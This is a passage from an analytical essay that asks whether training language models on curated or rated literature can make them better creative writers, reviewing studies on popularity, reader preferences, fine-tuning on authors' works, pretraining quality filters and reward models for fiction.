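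Music Lab gives some idea of how much the audience matters. Salganik and Watts repeated the column experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international. The counts influenced them in much the same way, but they liked different songs. The songs' appeal to this group correlated at only 0.37 with their appeal to the earlier group. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight younger worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two older ones.

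### Poems that are easy to like

Even if a curator solved all these problems by asking a balanced sample of readers to judge texts separately, without seeing scores or prizes, the readers might still prefer work that is easy to take in. A 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh offers evidence for this. They had non-experts in poetry read poems by ten famous poets and AI imitations of them. Creamer reports in *AI Poetry Rated Better Than Poems Written By Humans* that the poets ranged from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky, and that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the imitations.

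Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. They also rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, according to eWeek. Admiration for AI doesn't explain the higher ratings, since people who were told that a machine wrote a poem rated it lower.

Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier for non-experts to understand because they were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for "incoherence generated by AI" (quoted in PsyPost). Porter told New Scientist that Emily Dickinson sometimes breaks her rhyme scheme on purpose, but the AI imitations of her never did. A reader who doesn't know Dickinson could easily take a broken rhyme for a mistake.

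This explanation is plausible, but a preference for the AI poems alone does not establish it. Some of the human poems are hard because their English is old, and a reader who struggles with Chaucer's vocabulary may not be rejecting complex poetry. Researchers could give some readers notes on the difficult words and allusions and see whether those readers then preferred the human poems.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed with the readers in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Even if he is right about the poems, that doesn't cast doubt on the ratings, because people can sincerely enjoy a banal poem. The readers had also encountered the poems in an experiment rather than over years of rereading. The students who repeatedly saw Thomas Kinkade's paintings came to like them less, and the same might happen with ChatGPT's verse.

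The study tested a model that is now several generations old, so it is poor evidence about what current models can write. Its evidence about readers is less likely to have dated, and it fits the finding by Bizzoni and colleagues that bestsellers tend to be easy to read and canonical novels hard. If a curator rewards whatever most people like at first sight, a model will probably learn to write clearly, rhyme regularly and avoid anything that looks like a mistake.

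### Where popularity is the right measure

Popularity has advantages over the canon as a source for a reading list. It records the choices of people who spent their own time, and often their own money, on a book that no course required. It can also correct for critics' narrow taste, for example by adding well-known genre novels that have none of Bizzoni and colleagues' marks of quality.

Popularity also predicts fairly well what similar people will choose. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds, and these averages agreed very closely between the first two Music Lab experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse, with each world treated as a judge, suggests that two single worlds would correlate at about 0.6, which makes one history a moderately good guide to another. A curator can't rerun history but could combine sales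 in different countries or votes on different sites, which would help to the extent that those audiences had not influenced one another.

Popularity is the right measure if the goal is writing that a large audience will enjoy, provided that audience resembles the one whose choices were counted. A publisher of holiday thrillers could reasonably train a model on bestsellers and ignore the critics. Popularity is also a sensible measure for judgement alignment if the aim is to predict the public's average response.

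Popularity is a poor measure of creativity because sales and upvotes are at best evidence of a work's value, not its originality. A highly original novel may have few readers because people didn't like it or because they never came across it. Low popularity alone doesn't show which happened, so unless there is a record of how many people tried such a work, a curator would do better to leave it unlabelled than to treat its low popularity as a negative judgment.

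For training, luck is probably a smaller problem than consistent bias. Suppose chance gives the worse story more votes in 30% of the pairs in a rated list. The better story still wins in the other 70%, and because the chance errors are unrelated to the text, a model with enough pairs can learn what the better stories have in common. A preference for easy poems favours the same features in pair after pair, so collecting more votes of the same kind would teach the model that preference more thoroughly, even while reducing the effect of luck.

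## What a model learns from the works alone

Suppose a curator overcomes these problems and chooses the right books. Premise 4 is that training a model on them passes on whatever makes them good. A model trained from a bare list gets only the texts, and it learns from them as it did in pretraining, by predicting the next word.

### What next-word training takes from a text

Say one of the books contains the phrase "her grief was a ladder". After the first four words, the model might give "burden" a probability of 20% and "ladder" a probability of 0.01%. Its error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the author's word, so the error is 9.2 for "ladder", compared with 1.6 if the word had been "burden". Training then makes "ladder" slightly more likely in similar places and the alternatives slightly less likely.

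Big prediction errors tend to cause big adjustments, so the model changes most where the author did something unexpected. An unexpected word may be an inventive choice, a misprint or part of a clumsy metaphor, and training treats all three the same way because the calculation doesn't measure whether the word was a good choice. The printed page also omits whatever the author crossed out. If the author replaced "staircase" with "ladder" in the third draft, the model doesn't learn that the author rejected "staircase", or why.

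A model trained on many authors learns their separate styles rather than simply averaging them. If half the reading list is written in very short sentences and half in very long ones, the model will begin in each style about half the time, and its first few lines will make it likely to continue in the same style. Adding more books by one author mostly changes how often the model writes in that author's style.

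In practice, no model learns from a reading list alone, because pretraining has already exposed it to reviews, criticism and literary gossip. In *Why We Like Things*, the designer and essayist Celine Nguyen quotes the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, who says that language models already incorporate "judgments of taste", including those in literary criticism. A model may therefore associate certain names and styles with praise before it sees the list.

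### A theorem about fitting human work

In *Can AI Be as Creative as Humans?*, Haonan Wang and colleagues make the most ambitious formal argument that fitting human work is enough. They treat creativity as relative and ask whether a model could pass for a new member of some group of human creators, such as nineteenth-century painters.

If the group is poets, the model receives partial information about each poet *c*, such as background, education and times, but not the poet's related poems. It then writes from that information. An evaluator, *L*, returns 0 if the model passes for the poet and 1 if it doesn't. The model is *δ-creative* if it passes with probability at least 1 − δ for a poet drawn at random from the group. If δ is 0.15, it has to pass for at least 85% of poets.

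Nobody can test every possible poet, so the researchers imagine testing *n* of them. The error E₀ is the share of those tests that the model fails. The theorem says that the model is δ-creative, with a confidence of at least 1 − t, if E₀ is below δ and

n ≥ ln(1/t) / (2(δ − E₀)²)

Suppose the model fails for 10% of the sampled poets (E₀ = 0.10), the target is δ = 0.15, and the acceptable risk of a misleading sample is 5% (t = 0.05). The test then needs ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.0 / 0.005 = 600 poets. Halving the margin between E₀ and δ raises that to about 2,400. A test on only 30 poets could not establish a δ below about 0.22, even if the model never failed.

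The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. The formula limits sampling error, but it assumes that the model already does well on the sample, which anyone who doubts the proposal would dispute. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address whether AI can fit the necessary data. The sampled poets also have to be new to the model, because otherwise it could memorise their poems, score a perfect E₀ and still fail with everyone else. A further result covers models trained on the sample itself, but it includes an overfitting term of unspecified size.

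They also restate the theorem for next-word prediction, which should make it apply directly to language models. In this version, they replace the evaluator in the calculation with an assumption that the evaluator cannot tell the model from the poet whenever the model's probabilities are within some distance τ of the poet's. They then divide the model's prediction error on each work by τ + H, where H is the entropy of the poet's writing, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

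In this version, even a model that matched the poet perfectly would have an average error of H, because the poet's word choices aren't fully predictable. Its score would be H / (H + τ), which is below 0.15 only if τ is more than 5.6 times H. An evaluator that tolerant is useless. If the poet's next word is on average as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely words, the evaluator would also have to accept a model that picked every word at random from a list of a million. The original version, with a real evaluator, is more useful.

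The theorem also requires information that a bare list, such as a folder of great novels, mostly leaves out. Wang and colleagues want each work to come with information about its creator and the conditions in which they made it, and they criticise the usual practice of just collecting more works. A process list is closer to what they want, though its records would have to be genuine and cover many people. In their account, having many creators matters more than having many works by each.

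### Fifty authors and 28 trained writers

In the closest experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) trained each model on the complete works of one author, which is nearly the opposite of curating a reading list. They started with 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, and recruited 28 writers to imitate them, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing.

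For each author, the researchers chose a passage of up to 450 words and described what happens in it. Three of the writers then wrote their own versions in the author's style. They worked from 20 sample excerpts and a description of the style, took as much time as they wanted, and earned $75 for each piece. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples.

The researchers then bought the complete works of the 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. They excluded the test passages from this training.

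The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written excerpt, and in another they chose the one closer in style to the author's original. No writer judged their own work. A 2026 revision of the paper gives these results:

| Readers | Judging | Odds ratio, prompting only | Odds ratio, after fine-tuning | AI's chance of winning, after fine-tuning |
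|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a higher ratio means they preferred the AI excerpt. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which makes preferences look larger than they are. The trained readers' ratio of 1.87 for quality (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.02) is a mild preference. The size of the change is more impressive, because the same readers had strongly disliked what the models wrote from a prompt.

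*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 companion paper with 131 general readers, instead reports which excerpt the majority preferred in each pair. When the models had only a prompt, trained readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and general readers in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, trained readers preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs and general readers in 68.9%.

Trained readers again agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, agreement on quality was 0.67 among trained readers and 0.12 among general readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the trained readers' preferences were split almost evenly overall, their high agreement suggests that the fine-tuned models clearly won some pairs and clearly lost others.

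### What fine-tuning changed

The books may have taught the models what is good about each author's writing, or they may just have stopped the models from writing like chatbots. There is good evidence that they did at least the latter. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers tended to reject excerpts that Pangram scored as more like AI writing, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. After fine-tuning, the clichés' contribution was close to zero.

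*Why AI writing is mid*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the chatty style of current models comes almost entirely from the training that follows pretraining. Base models can produce great writing, but not reliably. If that is right, an author's books help partly by undoing some of the later training.

Models trained on an author's complete works did no better on style or quality when the author had written more. Judging by the training costs, the complete works ranged from about one million to eleven million tokens. If the models had been learning each author's craft from nothing, more text should have helped. The result fits Lambert's elicitation view that light training draws out abilities a model already has.

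Losing bad habits such as using clichés can't fully explain why the fine-tuned models also beat trained writers at sounding like particular authors. Fine-tuning must have either taught the models those authors' styles or made them better at using what they had already learned about them.

The experiment didn't include a model trained on mediocre books, the comparison the reading-list proposal most needs. All 30 authors are admired, so the results can't show how much the quality of the writing mattered. A model trained on forgettable novels might lose its chatbot habits just as thoroughly. If readers then liked its prose as much, the choice of books would matter much less than the proposal assumes.

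Results also varied between authors. With all readers counted together, the fine-tuned model beat the trained writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. But it improved on prompting for only 24, and for one author its win rate fell by 14 percentage points.

### What the readers were rewarding

All the readers had to explain their choices, and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* compares their reasons. General readers mostly wanted writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Trained readers wrote longer explanations and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's point of view and how particular images worked, and they often picked out the same strengths and faults. Two of them separately praised a comparison to an enamel-blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed.

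A few weeks later, the researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them which of the excerpts they had preferred were by AI. Several were distressed, and some doubted their own judgement. One said they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and might have chosen easier writing over something more distinctive. Such a preference could favour the models even when experts are judging. But the comment is only suggestive, because the writer may have been looking for an excuse after an unwelcome result.

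Another writer thought the graduate programmes push everyone towards the same voice, much as AI does. If so, a more varied group of writers might have produced more distinctive excerpts.

### What the experiment leaves untested

The researchers supplied the content of every excerpt, so the experiment provides very little evidence about original ideas. In the example from Marilynne Robinson, the human version and the fine-tuned model's version both include a berry that tastes sweeter for being longed for, a statue of a woman and Lot's wife, all of which came from the description of Robinson's passage. The model's version has better rhythm, as one trained reader noted, but Robinson had already imagined these details.

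Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that choosing words, syntax and voice is itself creative work. They are right, so the task is more than mechanical copying. But the task doesn't include deciding what to write about, which is a large part of what people admire in a writer.

The experiment also doesn't test long works. A 450-word passage can show control of a sentence or an image, but it is too short to show a character changing over 300 pages or a plot resolving. The researchers say the models couldn't write coherent long narratives without human help. A good novel needs good short passages, but many manuscripts that have plenty of them still fail.

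Each model also imitated an existing author's voice rather than developing its own, and so did the human writers. That makes the comparison fair but puts the writers at a disadvantage, because they do not normally imitate other authors. The fine-tuning data was also, on average, 583 times as long as the material in the prompts, although the writers could choose which authors to imitate and may have known their books well.

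All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results for prompting are weak evidence of what a current model would do with the same instructions. They may still have dated less than results in other fields. Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* (2026) argues that the quality of models' writing has stagnated while their coding and mathematics have gone from acceptable to superhuman. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54% preferred the AI's.

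### Books the model already knows

Fine-tuning on literature can also make a model reproduce books from its pretraining data. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on published fiction, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books excluded from the fine-tuning. In the most extreme cases, the models reproduced 85 to 90% of a book, and the longest unbroken passage was more than 460 words.

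The researchers counted a word as reproduced if it fell within a run of at least five matching words in any of 100 attempts at a passage. By this measure, GPT-4o reproduced 49% of a book on average when the fine-tuning and the test used different authors, up from 7% before fine-tuning. Control tests suggest that chance explains little of this total, but about three-quarters of the reproduced words were in runs of fewer than ten, so most of the overlap consisted of scattered short phrases rather than long copied passages. In Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, however, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book.

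A model fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other writers. In a test on one novel, *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's books had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books reconnects a model with what it stored in pretraining. Their test of Llama 3.1 supports this. The base model reproduced a lot of text, the version with further training reproduced very little, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of it back.

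This complicates the imitation experiment, which Chakrabarty worked on as well. Leaving a passage out of fine-tuning doesn't remove it from a model that may have been trained on the whole book years earlier. But the researchers checked for copying, and found no verbatim text from the training books and only a low overlap between the models' excerpts and the originals. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely to explain the readers' preference, though the models may have reused phrases from elsewhere.

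Pretraining had probably included at least some work by all 30 authors. If fine-tuning on their books mainly brought out what the model had already learned, a list of unpublished manuscripts might work less well, however good they were. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on an accomplished writer whose work has never appeared online.

### The reading list inside pretraining

If a short list draws on what a model learned in pretraining, the selection of pretraining text matters too. Developers have long selected it with something like a crude reading list. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers collect a small set of texts they consider good, train a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, score all the web pages, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

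The good set has varied between models. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), GPT-3's consisted of Wikipedia, books and WebText, while LLaMA's consisted of pages that Wikipedia cites. WebText came from websites linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so popularity played a part here as well.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and compared its scores with human judgements. The filter scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below Pulitzer-winning fiction and nonfiction, and even below the amateur fiction in BookCorpus. On essays from an English-language exam, its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. It scored reliable and unreliable news sites about the same.

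The filter also favoured writing from richer, more urban and better-educated areas, as Gururangan and colleagues found when they ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Each effect was fairly small. Doubling local house prices, for example, went with a rise of one percentage point in the score. In opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points, a penalty that makes little sense for literature.

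*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* offers a partial explanation. The classifier gives the most weight to the good texts that least resemble ordinary web pages, so a page can score well by being unlike the web, whether or not it resembles the best writing. The classifier may also score an excellent story told in a casual voice like a forum post.

More recent filters often look for educational value. The developers of Solar Open, a language model released in 2026, scored documents from 0 to 5 on how well they suited primary and grade school teaching. By the last phase described in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), they kept only the top 35%. That makes sense for a model that has to explain science, but Ottessa Moshfegh's fiction, which the researchers describe in their style notes as grotesque and perverse, would probably score badly. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*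 (2026) examines whether such filters recognise educational text or just text that reads like an encyclopedia.

These filters may do less harm to literature than their scores suggest. They mainly sort web pages, and GPT-3's filter used books as examples of good text. Developers often add collections of books separately, so a prize-winning play in one of those collections could get into the training data without passing a filter. Poems and stories that exist only on websites still have to pass it. A curator who wants a model to draw on them would have to intervene during pretraining, because a short list at the end can't make up for works the model was never trained on.

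### Half a million books and Lydia Davis

Nguyen argues that reading hundreds of thousands of books has not made models good writers. She infers from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors, at about $3,000 a book, that the company's models have "read" at least 482,460 books. A person who read a book a week for 60 years would need about 155 lifetimes to read that many. Yet she writes that even Claude Opus 4.8 hasn't produced a short story she enjoys more than those of Lydia Davis or Jessi Jezewska Stevens, who have almost certainly read far fewer books.

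Her comparison reflects one reader's taste, and it sets the model against two exceptional writers. Most people who have read thousands of books can't write like Davis either. But the comparison does show that a huge amount of reading isn't enough, which is a problem for anyone who expects scale alone to produce creativity.

Someone who favours reading lists could agree with all of this. Nguyen says selectivity seems to matter more than scale for the best creative work, and a curated list is selective. But she doubts that people develop taste by following lists of approved works. Reading only Pulitzer and Nobel winners would be borrowing someone else's taste. As a young product designer, she kept looking at avant-garde Belgian fashion from the 1990s, though screenshots of business software would have been more obviously useful. June Huh, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics, had earlier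 dropped out of high school to become a poet.

No curator would think to put Belgian fashion on a reading list for software designers. But a model's pretraining data is full of things that seem irrelevant to any particular task, so a lack of variety can't be what separates the model from Nguyen. The difference may be that she followed her own interests from one thing to the next, while a model is trained on whatever its developers collect. A curator could try to reproduce such a path by training a model on the books one writer read, in the order she read them, but not on the books she wrote. Nobody knows whether that would help, and few writers keep good enough records of their reading.

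Davis is also one of the 30 authors whose complete works Chakrabarty and colleagues used for fine-tuning. But readers compared the Davis model's writing only with imitations of her by trained writers, because they might have recognised her own work or found it online. A fairer answer to Nguyen would compare new, unpublished stories by Davis with stories by a model trained on everything she had published before.

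## What a model learns from ratings of works

A rated list, unlike Davis's collected stories, includes people's verdicts, which developers usually use to train a reward model. The quality of the result depends on whose verdicts they use and how they handle disagreements.

### From pairs of stories to a score

To turn preferences between pairs of works into scores, developers usually use a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every work has a score, r, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that a reader prefers one work to the other:

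P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two works with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A work that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 creative professionals made 11,012 comparisons between marketing ideas by language models. The best model scored about 0.45 points higher than the worst, so the formula gives it only a 61% chance of being preferred in a comparison between the two.

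Bradley and Terry's method can only score works that people have already compared. A reward model extends it to new works by calculating r from the text. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues took existing language models, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the whole network on pairs of stories. The error for each pair is calculated as in next-word training, but from the probability that the formula gives to the readers' choice. If the network scores the winning story at 1 and the losing story at 2, that probability is 27% and the error is 1.31. Training then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. If the winner already leads by 3, the error is only 0.05 and training changes very little.

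To do well on new pairs, the network has to find features that winning stories tend to share. The label records only which story won, so the network never learns how strongly readers preferred it, who they were, or why they chose it.

### Reddit voters as judges

LitBench comes close to putting the reading-list proposal into practice, and its paper states the proposal more plainly than most. Fein and colleagues write that judging literature is rooted in emotion and shared experience, which models lack, but that models can have people's combined preferences. They conclude that "perhaps aligning models with human creativity amounts to curating a great reading list". They cite the similarity of required reading across graduate writing programmes as evidence that people's preferences converge, but their own labels come from voters on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum.

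The votes needed a lot of cleaning. Older posts have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the more recent one. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with nearly equal votes. The longer story had won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

Cleaning the data mattered more than adding to it. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs of stories, chosen without regard to posting times, levelled off at 65% accuracy. When trained on more than a million pairs that accounted for posting times but not length, it reached 70%, but it usually gave the longer story the higher score. The 43,827 cleaned pairs produced better results than either larger set.

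The best of the larger reward models agreed with the voters on 78% of 2,480 pairs, all posted after the training stories. That is a good result, although the cleaning had also removed the closest contests from the test. No filter corrected for herding among the voters or for their demographics (mostly male, educated and middle-aged, according to surveys that Fein and colleagues cite). When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found many of the losers dry or confusing, while the winners often had a clever joke or an unexpected twist, which suits a 550-word forum story better than it suits most novels.

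The score was less useful on new stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%, a disappointing difference for stories from opposite ends of a group of 64. Either the score works less well on machine-written fiction, or the 64 stories were so alike that people had little reason to prefer one over another.

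### Trained annotators, screenwriters and other models

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces *WritingPreferenceBench*, a test set that uses more careful judges than Reddit's voters. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 genres, from poetry to advertising copy. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of texts if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one and the scores differed by at least a point. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs of very different lengths, which left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

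Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, barely better than guessing. The researchers conclude that ordinary preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors. This is plausible, but the test was hard for these models, which are general-purpose or, in the case of Nvidia's AceMath, meant for mathematics. One of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, also chose correctly in 62.6% of the English pairs, far too many to be luck.

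The study's headline figure of 81.8%, for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, comes from a single model on the English pairs. The three models of this type average about 65% across both languages. The study also reports large swings between genres, such as scores from 18% to 90% on Chinese poetry, but that genre probably had only 11 pairs, since nearly all its scores are exact multiples of 1/11.

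Human labels are expensive, and some developers get most of their labels from other language models. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a reward model must pick the preferred story out of four. Four language models ranked most of the stories. People checked the rankings and ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed strongly.

Xia and colleagues' training data depends even more on language models. Of about 100,000 pairs, only some 6,000 record which of two stories more people had read on Douban, a Chinese website. In about 30,000, a story by a person wins over a version that a language model deliberately made worse. In another 10,000, models wrote both stories, but only the winning model was given a human author's continuation of the plot. For most of the rest, a language model chose between two machine-written stories. Xia and colleagues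 found that existing reward models tended to score stories by models above stories by people, and that theirs did so less. Their training data partly guarantees this, because the human story always wins in those 30,000 pairs.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) combined both sources in *Rewarding Creativity*. Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, and the researchers added pairs on which several language models agreed. Their reward model writes an analysis of both stories before choosing between them.

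For each project, the table compares the best reward model trained on story preferences with the best general-purpose language model that had no such training.

| Whose judgement the test labels record | Trained reward model | General-purpose model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit voters | 78% | 73% | 50% |
| Eleven trained annotators | Not tested | 69% (English only) | 50% |
| Professional screenwriters | 68% | 62% | 50% |
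| Four language models, with people checking | 75% | 66% | 25% |

Training on story preferences adds between five and nine percentage points. This gain is useful, but its size suggests that much of the information a reward model needs about fiction is already in a language model that has not been trained on the ratings. The general-purpose models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

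The projects got opposite results from having a reward model reason in writing before it judged. On the Reddit pairs, written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. On the screenwriters' pairs, a reward model that reasoned got 68%, against 54% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. This may be because the tasks differed. Screenwriters compared continuations of a story with a given outline and cast of characters, so there were specific things to check, whereas a Reddit voter may have chosen a story just because its ending was funny.

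### Training a writer towards the score

A reward model can improve results without changing the language model, by picking the best of several drafts. To change the language model, developers have it write several drafts for the same prompt, and the reward model scores each one. Training then makes the word choices in above-average drafts more likely and those in below-average drafts less likely. If four drafts score 1, 2, 2 and 3, training moves the language model towards the draft that scored 3 and away from the one that scored 1, while the two average drafts have no effect. The process repeats with new drafts, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the language model may produce strange texts that the reward model overrates.

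Li and colleagues' experiment also compares, fairly directly, an unrated list with a rated one. They fine-tuned a large model on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trained it further towards their reward model's score. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the further-trained model's stories 72% of the time and those from fine-tuning alone 18% of the time, with the rest tied. The further-trained model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 59% to 25%. The ratings therefore added a lot to what the model had learned from the excerpts, at least for continuing a story from an outline. The accuracy of the score mattered too. The main version won 63% of its comparisons with a model trained in the same way towards the weaker Bradley-Terry score.

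Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the writing model directly on the pairs. Suppose training has made a winning text twice as likely as it was at the start, and the losing text half as likely. The ratio of these changes is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. That logarithm, multiplied by a constant, replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training continues until the ratios between winners and losers are large.

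In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this to psychologists' data, which contained more than 200,000 responses to over 30 creativity tests. Between two and 75 people had rated each response. One pair in *MuCE Pref*, the published training set, consists of two solutions to a problem faced by Becky, a student who works part-time at a pizzeria whose owner has always treated her well. On a scale from 10 to 50, raters gave one solution 34 for originality and the other 24, so the first counts as the winner.

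The researchers gave a pair more weight if its winning answer differed from other good answers to the same prompt, or if another language model found the answer hard to predict. In blind comparisons, people judged this version's sentence completions more creative than those of every rival, including GPT-4o. But the test had only four prompts and 320 comparisons, about 16 for each pairing of models.

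A version that also gave weight to quality did slightly worse with these readers. The researchers see a trade-off between quality and the rest of creativity, but the problem may be the quality score itself. It came from a general-purpose reward model that picked the right story only 33% of the time in Xia and colleagues' four-way test.

### The argument about a single taste

All of these systems give a work one score for everybody. In 2024 the essayist Gwern Branwen complained in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that hardly any test of language models measured diversity or creativity. An argument about single scores followed on LessWrong, an online forum.

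In the discussion *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity*, a commenter proposed copying the developers of image generators, who train one model to score how attractive a picture is and then train the generator to produce pictures that score highly. The commenter thought this could work for fiction and poetry, given enough judgements from people with good taste, such as editors and literary talent scouts. Developers could also use existing records as labels, including total sales, literary awards, critical rankings and good reviewers' opinions.

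The commenter accepted that this would teach a single aesthetic, like the recognisable look of Midjourney's images, and that pushing it too far leads to sameness. For finer control, developers could train a model on documents that put several reviews of a work before the work itself. A user could then describe the reviews a story should deserve, and the model would write the story. With the reviews placed after the work, the same documents could train a model to review new work from different points of view and estimate its sales.

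Branwen argued that even a well-trained score would not be close to most people's judgement. "Preference learning involves almost no learning of preferences," he wrote, comparing the result to a suit cut to fit everyone that fits nobody. The problem gets worse as developers select more strictly, because a work that is one in 10,000 by the average score is unlikely to be one in 10,000 for any particular person. Branwen had recently asked the developer of a new image generator and a senior person at a language-model company how much of the variation in their ratings came from differences between raters, and neither knew. He suspected that many datasets don't even record who gave which rating.

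He thought hiring raters with better taste would not help, because it would only change whose lowest common denominator the model learns. He compared the search for a single measure of quality to declaring the Big Mac the ideal food. Reviews at the start of a document would help only if the model used them to infer individual reviewers' tastes, and in that case it would be better to train on individuals explicitly. He added that people whose writing is well represented in the training data might already get better results, because a model can infer what they like.

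Another commenter suggested replacing ratings with a measure of how much less surprising a text becomes once a model has learned from it, following an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A good new theory would become less surprising, while random letters would not. Branwen doubted that this captures what people mean by creativity, and objected that the companies with the leading models don't release the probabilities needed for the measurement.

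### Book deals, awards and followers as labels

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since done something very like what the first commenter proposed. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from jokes to mathematics, with records of how people received them. For fiction, the records include book deals, magazine selections, awards, follower counts and upvotes.

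The researchers wanted to know how much of people's taste can be put into words. For each kind of record, they trained one model on the texts and another on scores for written criteria, such as whether a story reads smoothly aloud. For stories on r/WritingPrompts, they used up to 144 criteria. The model trained on the criteria scores had a 67% chance of ranking a random popular story above a random unpopular one, compared with 79% for the model trained on the texts. The 79% fell to about 74% when the researchers removed the influence of features unrelated to quality.

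The result supports premise 2, because the model learned something about popular stories from the verdicts that a long list of criteria did not capture. Two people read texts from several fields on which the trained model had done much better than the criteria. The readers often found these texts clear, surprising or new, qualities that are easier to notice than to define. For experts' lists of the best stories, however, the written criteria worked as well as the full model, so a curator who follows experts may be able to state the list's standards.

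Spangher and colleagues show that there is a shared taste for a model to learn. This doesn't answer Branwen, because they group personal preference with noise and set it aside, and they don't show that shared taste alone is enough to satisfy a reader.

### Two stories and a divided readership

Suppose half of all readers give story A 10 out of 10 and the other half give it 2, while everyone gives story B 7. A's average is 6, so B ranks higher by average score. If everyone got B, the average rating would be 7, but if each reader got the story they liked better, it would be 8.5.

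Asking the same readers to compare the two works directly gives a different result. Half prefer A and half prefer B, so the works tie, and the comparison doesn't record how strongly readers feel. If 55% of readers preferred A, it would win the direct comparison, but B would still have the higher average rating. A's average would be higher only if more than 62.5% of readers preferred it.

Comparisons with other stories can break the tie in B's favour. If we add a dull story, C, that everyone rates 5, all readers prefer B to C, but only half prefer A to C. If readers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B about 0.76 above A, which predicts that 68% of readers prefer B to A, when exactly half do. A writer trained to maximise these scores would learn to write like B rather than A.

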